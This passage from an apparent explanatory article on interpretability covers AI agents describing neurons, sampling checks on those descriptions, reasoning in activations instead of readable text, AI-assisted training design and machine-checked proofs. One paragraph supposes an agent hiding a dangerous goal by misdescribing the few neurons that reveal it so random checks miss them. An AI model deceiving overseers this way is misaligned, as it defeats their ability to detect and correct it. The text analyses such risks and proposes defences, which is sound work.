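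AI models also scored the descriptions. Khan and colleagues used two judges and kept the lower score, which agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 17 parts. Scoring is harder for networks that nobody built from a known program. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with researchers' published ones, and the agent seemed competitive. But the model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published findings, and it could guess others from superficial clues.

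Published explanations weren't always reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in a wider sample that token received the most attention only 42% of the time. Haklay and colleagues propose checking whether parts that supposedly do the same job can replace one another, a test that doesn't need a human answer.

Tests like this reduce the problem of one opaque system explaining another. If a description correctly predicts what an intervention will do, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. But people can't check every description themselves. Suppose an agent describes all 1.6 million neurons in Qwen3-32B, and people check 1,000 descriptions at random and find no mistakes. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the descriptions are wrong, which still allows for up to 4,800 errors.

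Scattered errors on this scale might do little harm. But an agent concealing a dangerous goal would need to misdescribe only the few neurons that reveal it, and a random sample would probably miss them. Researchers could have agents from different developers describe the same neurons and look for disagreements. They could also plant flaws to see which agents report them. These checks would work less well if the agents shared blind spots.

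### Reasoning without words

Current models have to write down intermediate results in long calculations, but engineers could remove this need by feeding a model's final activations back into its first layer. A model with 50 layers could then do a 200-step calculation in four passes without writing down any intermediate results.

Passing on activations instead of written tokens would also let the model carry more information from one step to the next. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 conveys less than 16 bits, while a list of 4,096 activations, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. In 2024 Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta built a small model of this kind, called Coconut. On a test of logical planning, it did better than a model that reasoned in writing, but it did worse on school maths problems. The next year, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion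 parameters that can repeat a block of layers as many times as a user chooses.

Levine says that new models are increasingly able to reason without a chain of thought. This doesn't show that companies have adopted designs like Coconut, which feed a model's activations back into it, because an ordinary transformer can also learn to do more within its layers. Astra still writes out reasoning that OpenAI can monitor. Companies publish little about the architecture of their best models, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them uses such a design.

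Researchers could still use tools such as the J-lens to examine the activations of a model that reasoned without words. But there would be no written reasoning that anyone can read, and those tools miss much of what a model does.

Competition might push companies towards such designs anyway. Levine gives the example of a trading program that makes more money than human traders, although its creators can't explain why. Firms that refuse to use such programs lose business to those that do. Readable designs have the same problem if they cost more. If the ParityTransformer's proportional extra cost stayed the same at larger sizes, a training run that now costs $100 million would cost between $800 million and $1.4 billion, and the resulting model would be no more capable. Few companies would pay this unless customers demanded it or the law required it. They would be more likely to adopt a design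 as cheap as Steerling's, or a method that can read ordinary networks.

### When AI systems help design the training

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual view of what people control: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The first half may become less true as AI systems do more of the research. In September 2026 Anthropic said, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure is the company's own estimate. It also doesn't show how many decisions about data, objectives or architecture Claude made, since research includes many other tasks.

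People can learn about a network from its training setup if they know the setup, even if they didn't choose it. McCoy and colleagues could have predicted the same errors if an AI had decided to train GPT-4 on next-word prediction. In a real example, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested the construction that sets the directions of the ParityTransformer's features. Mack and colleagues then proved that the overlap between any two different directions is never more than 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the number of activations. With 2,048 activations, this limit is about 0.045, on a scale where 1 means the directions are identical. People learn as much about the design from this proof as they would if a person had thought of the construction.

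People could lose the knowledge that comes from making training choices themselves. An engineer who writes an objective usually knows what it is for and which alternatives failed. If an AI writes thousands of reward programs and selects the training documents, perhaps no one will know these things. Reading the documents might not reveal a problem, either. Someone reading the lists of numbers that passed on a liking for owls would have had to know which model wrote them to suspect a problem.

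Good records could preserve much of this knowledge. They would include the source of every document, the name of any model that wrote or selected it, every version of the training code and reward programs, the random seeds, and copies of the network saved during training. People could then change one of the AI's choices, retrain a small model and see what difference the choice made. The records should also describe the options the AI rejected and the experiments it ran. Its stated reasons would be useful as hypotheses to test.

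But records don't help if nobody understands them. If an AI documented every decision but no team had time to read the records, the result would be much like the operational opacity that Horvitz and West fear. The audits proposed for automated research would require developers to explain their work without AI help, and they could be extended to choices that an AI made and a person only approved.

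### Proofs that people can check but may not understand

In mathematics, people can already know that a result is right without understanding it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by a model it had not made public. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a small, well-tested program check every step. Anyone who has the files can repeat this check without trusting OpenAI or its model. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians still have to check those in the usual way.

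Even a successful check shows only that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Levine imagines a tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. A statement can also be true only because it applies to nothing. Suppose a theorem is meant to cover every network that satisfies two conditions, but no network can satisfy both as written. Lean will accept a proof that all such networks are safe, because there are none. Someone therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, even if a computer checks everything in between.

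A person who has done this knows that the result is true but may have no idea why. Levine cites the mathematician William Thurston, who thought the purpose of his profession was to advance human understanding of mathematics. By that standard, a proof that no one can follow achieves little of that purpose.

The same could happen with proofs about AI systems. An AI might design its successor and supply a machine-checked proof that the successor will never take a certain kind of action. If people had stated the property correctly, and the proof covered the system as it would really run, they would know that the successor will never take that kind of action, but they might still not know how it works or what its parts represent. The proof also wouldn't cover dangers that nobody had thought to include in the statement.

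A checked proof can still be a starting point for understanding. Mathematicians often find simpler arguments once they know a result is true, and the grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas by studying moves they already had reason to trust. But this takes time, and AI systems may produce results much faster than people can study them.
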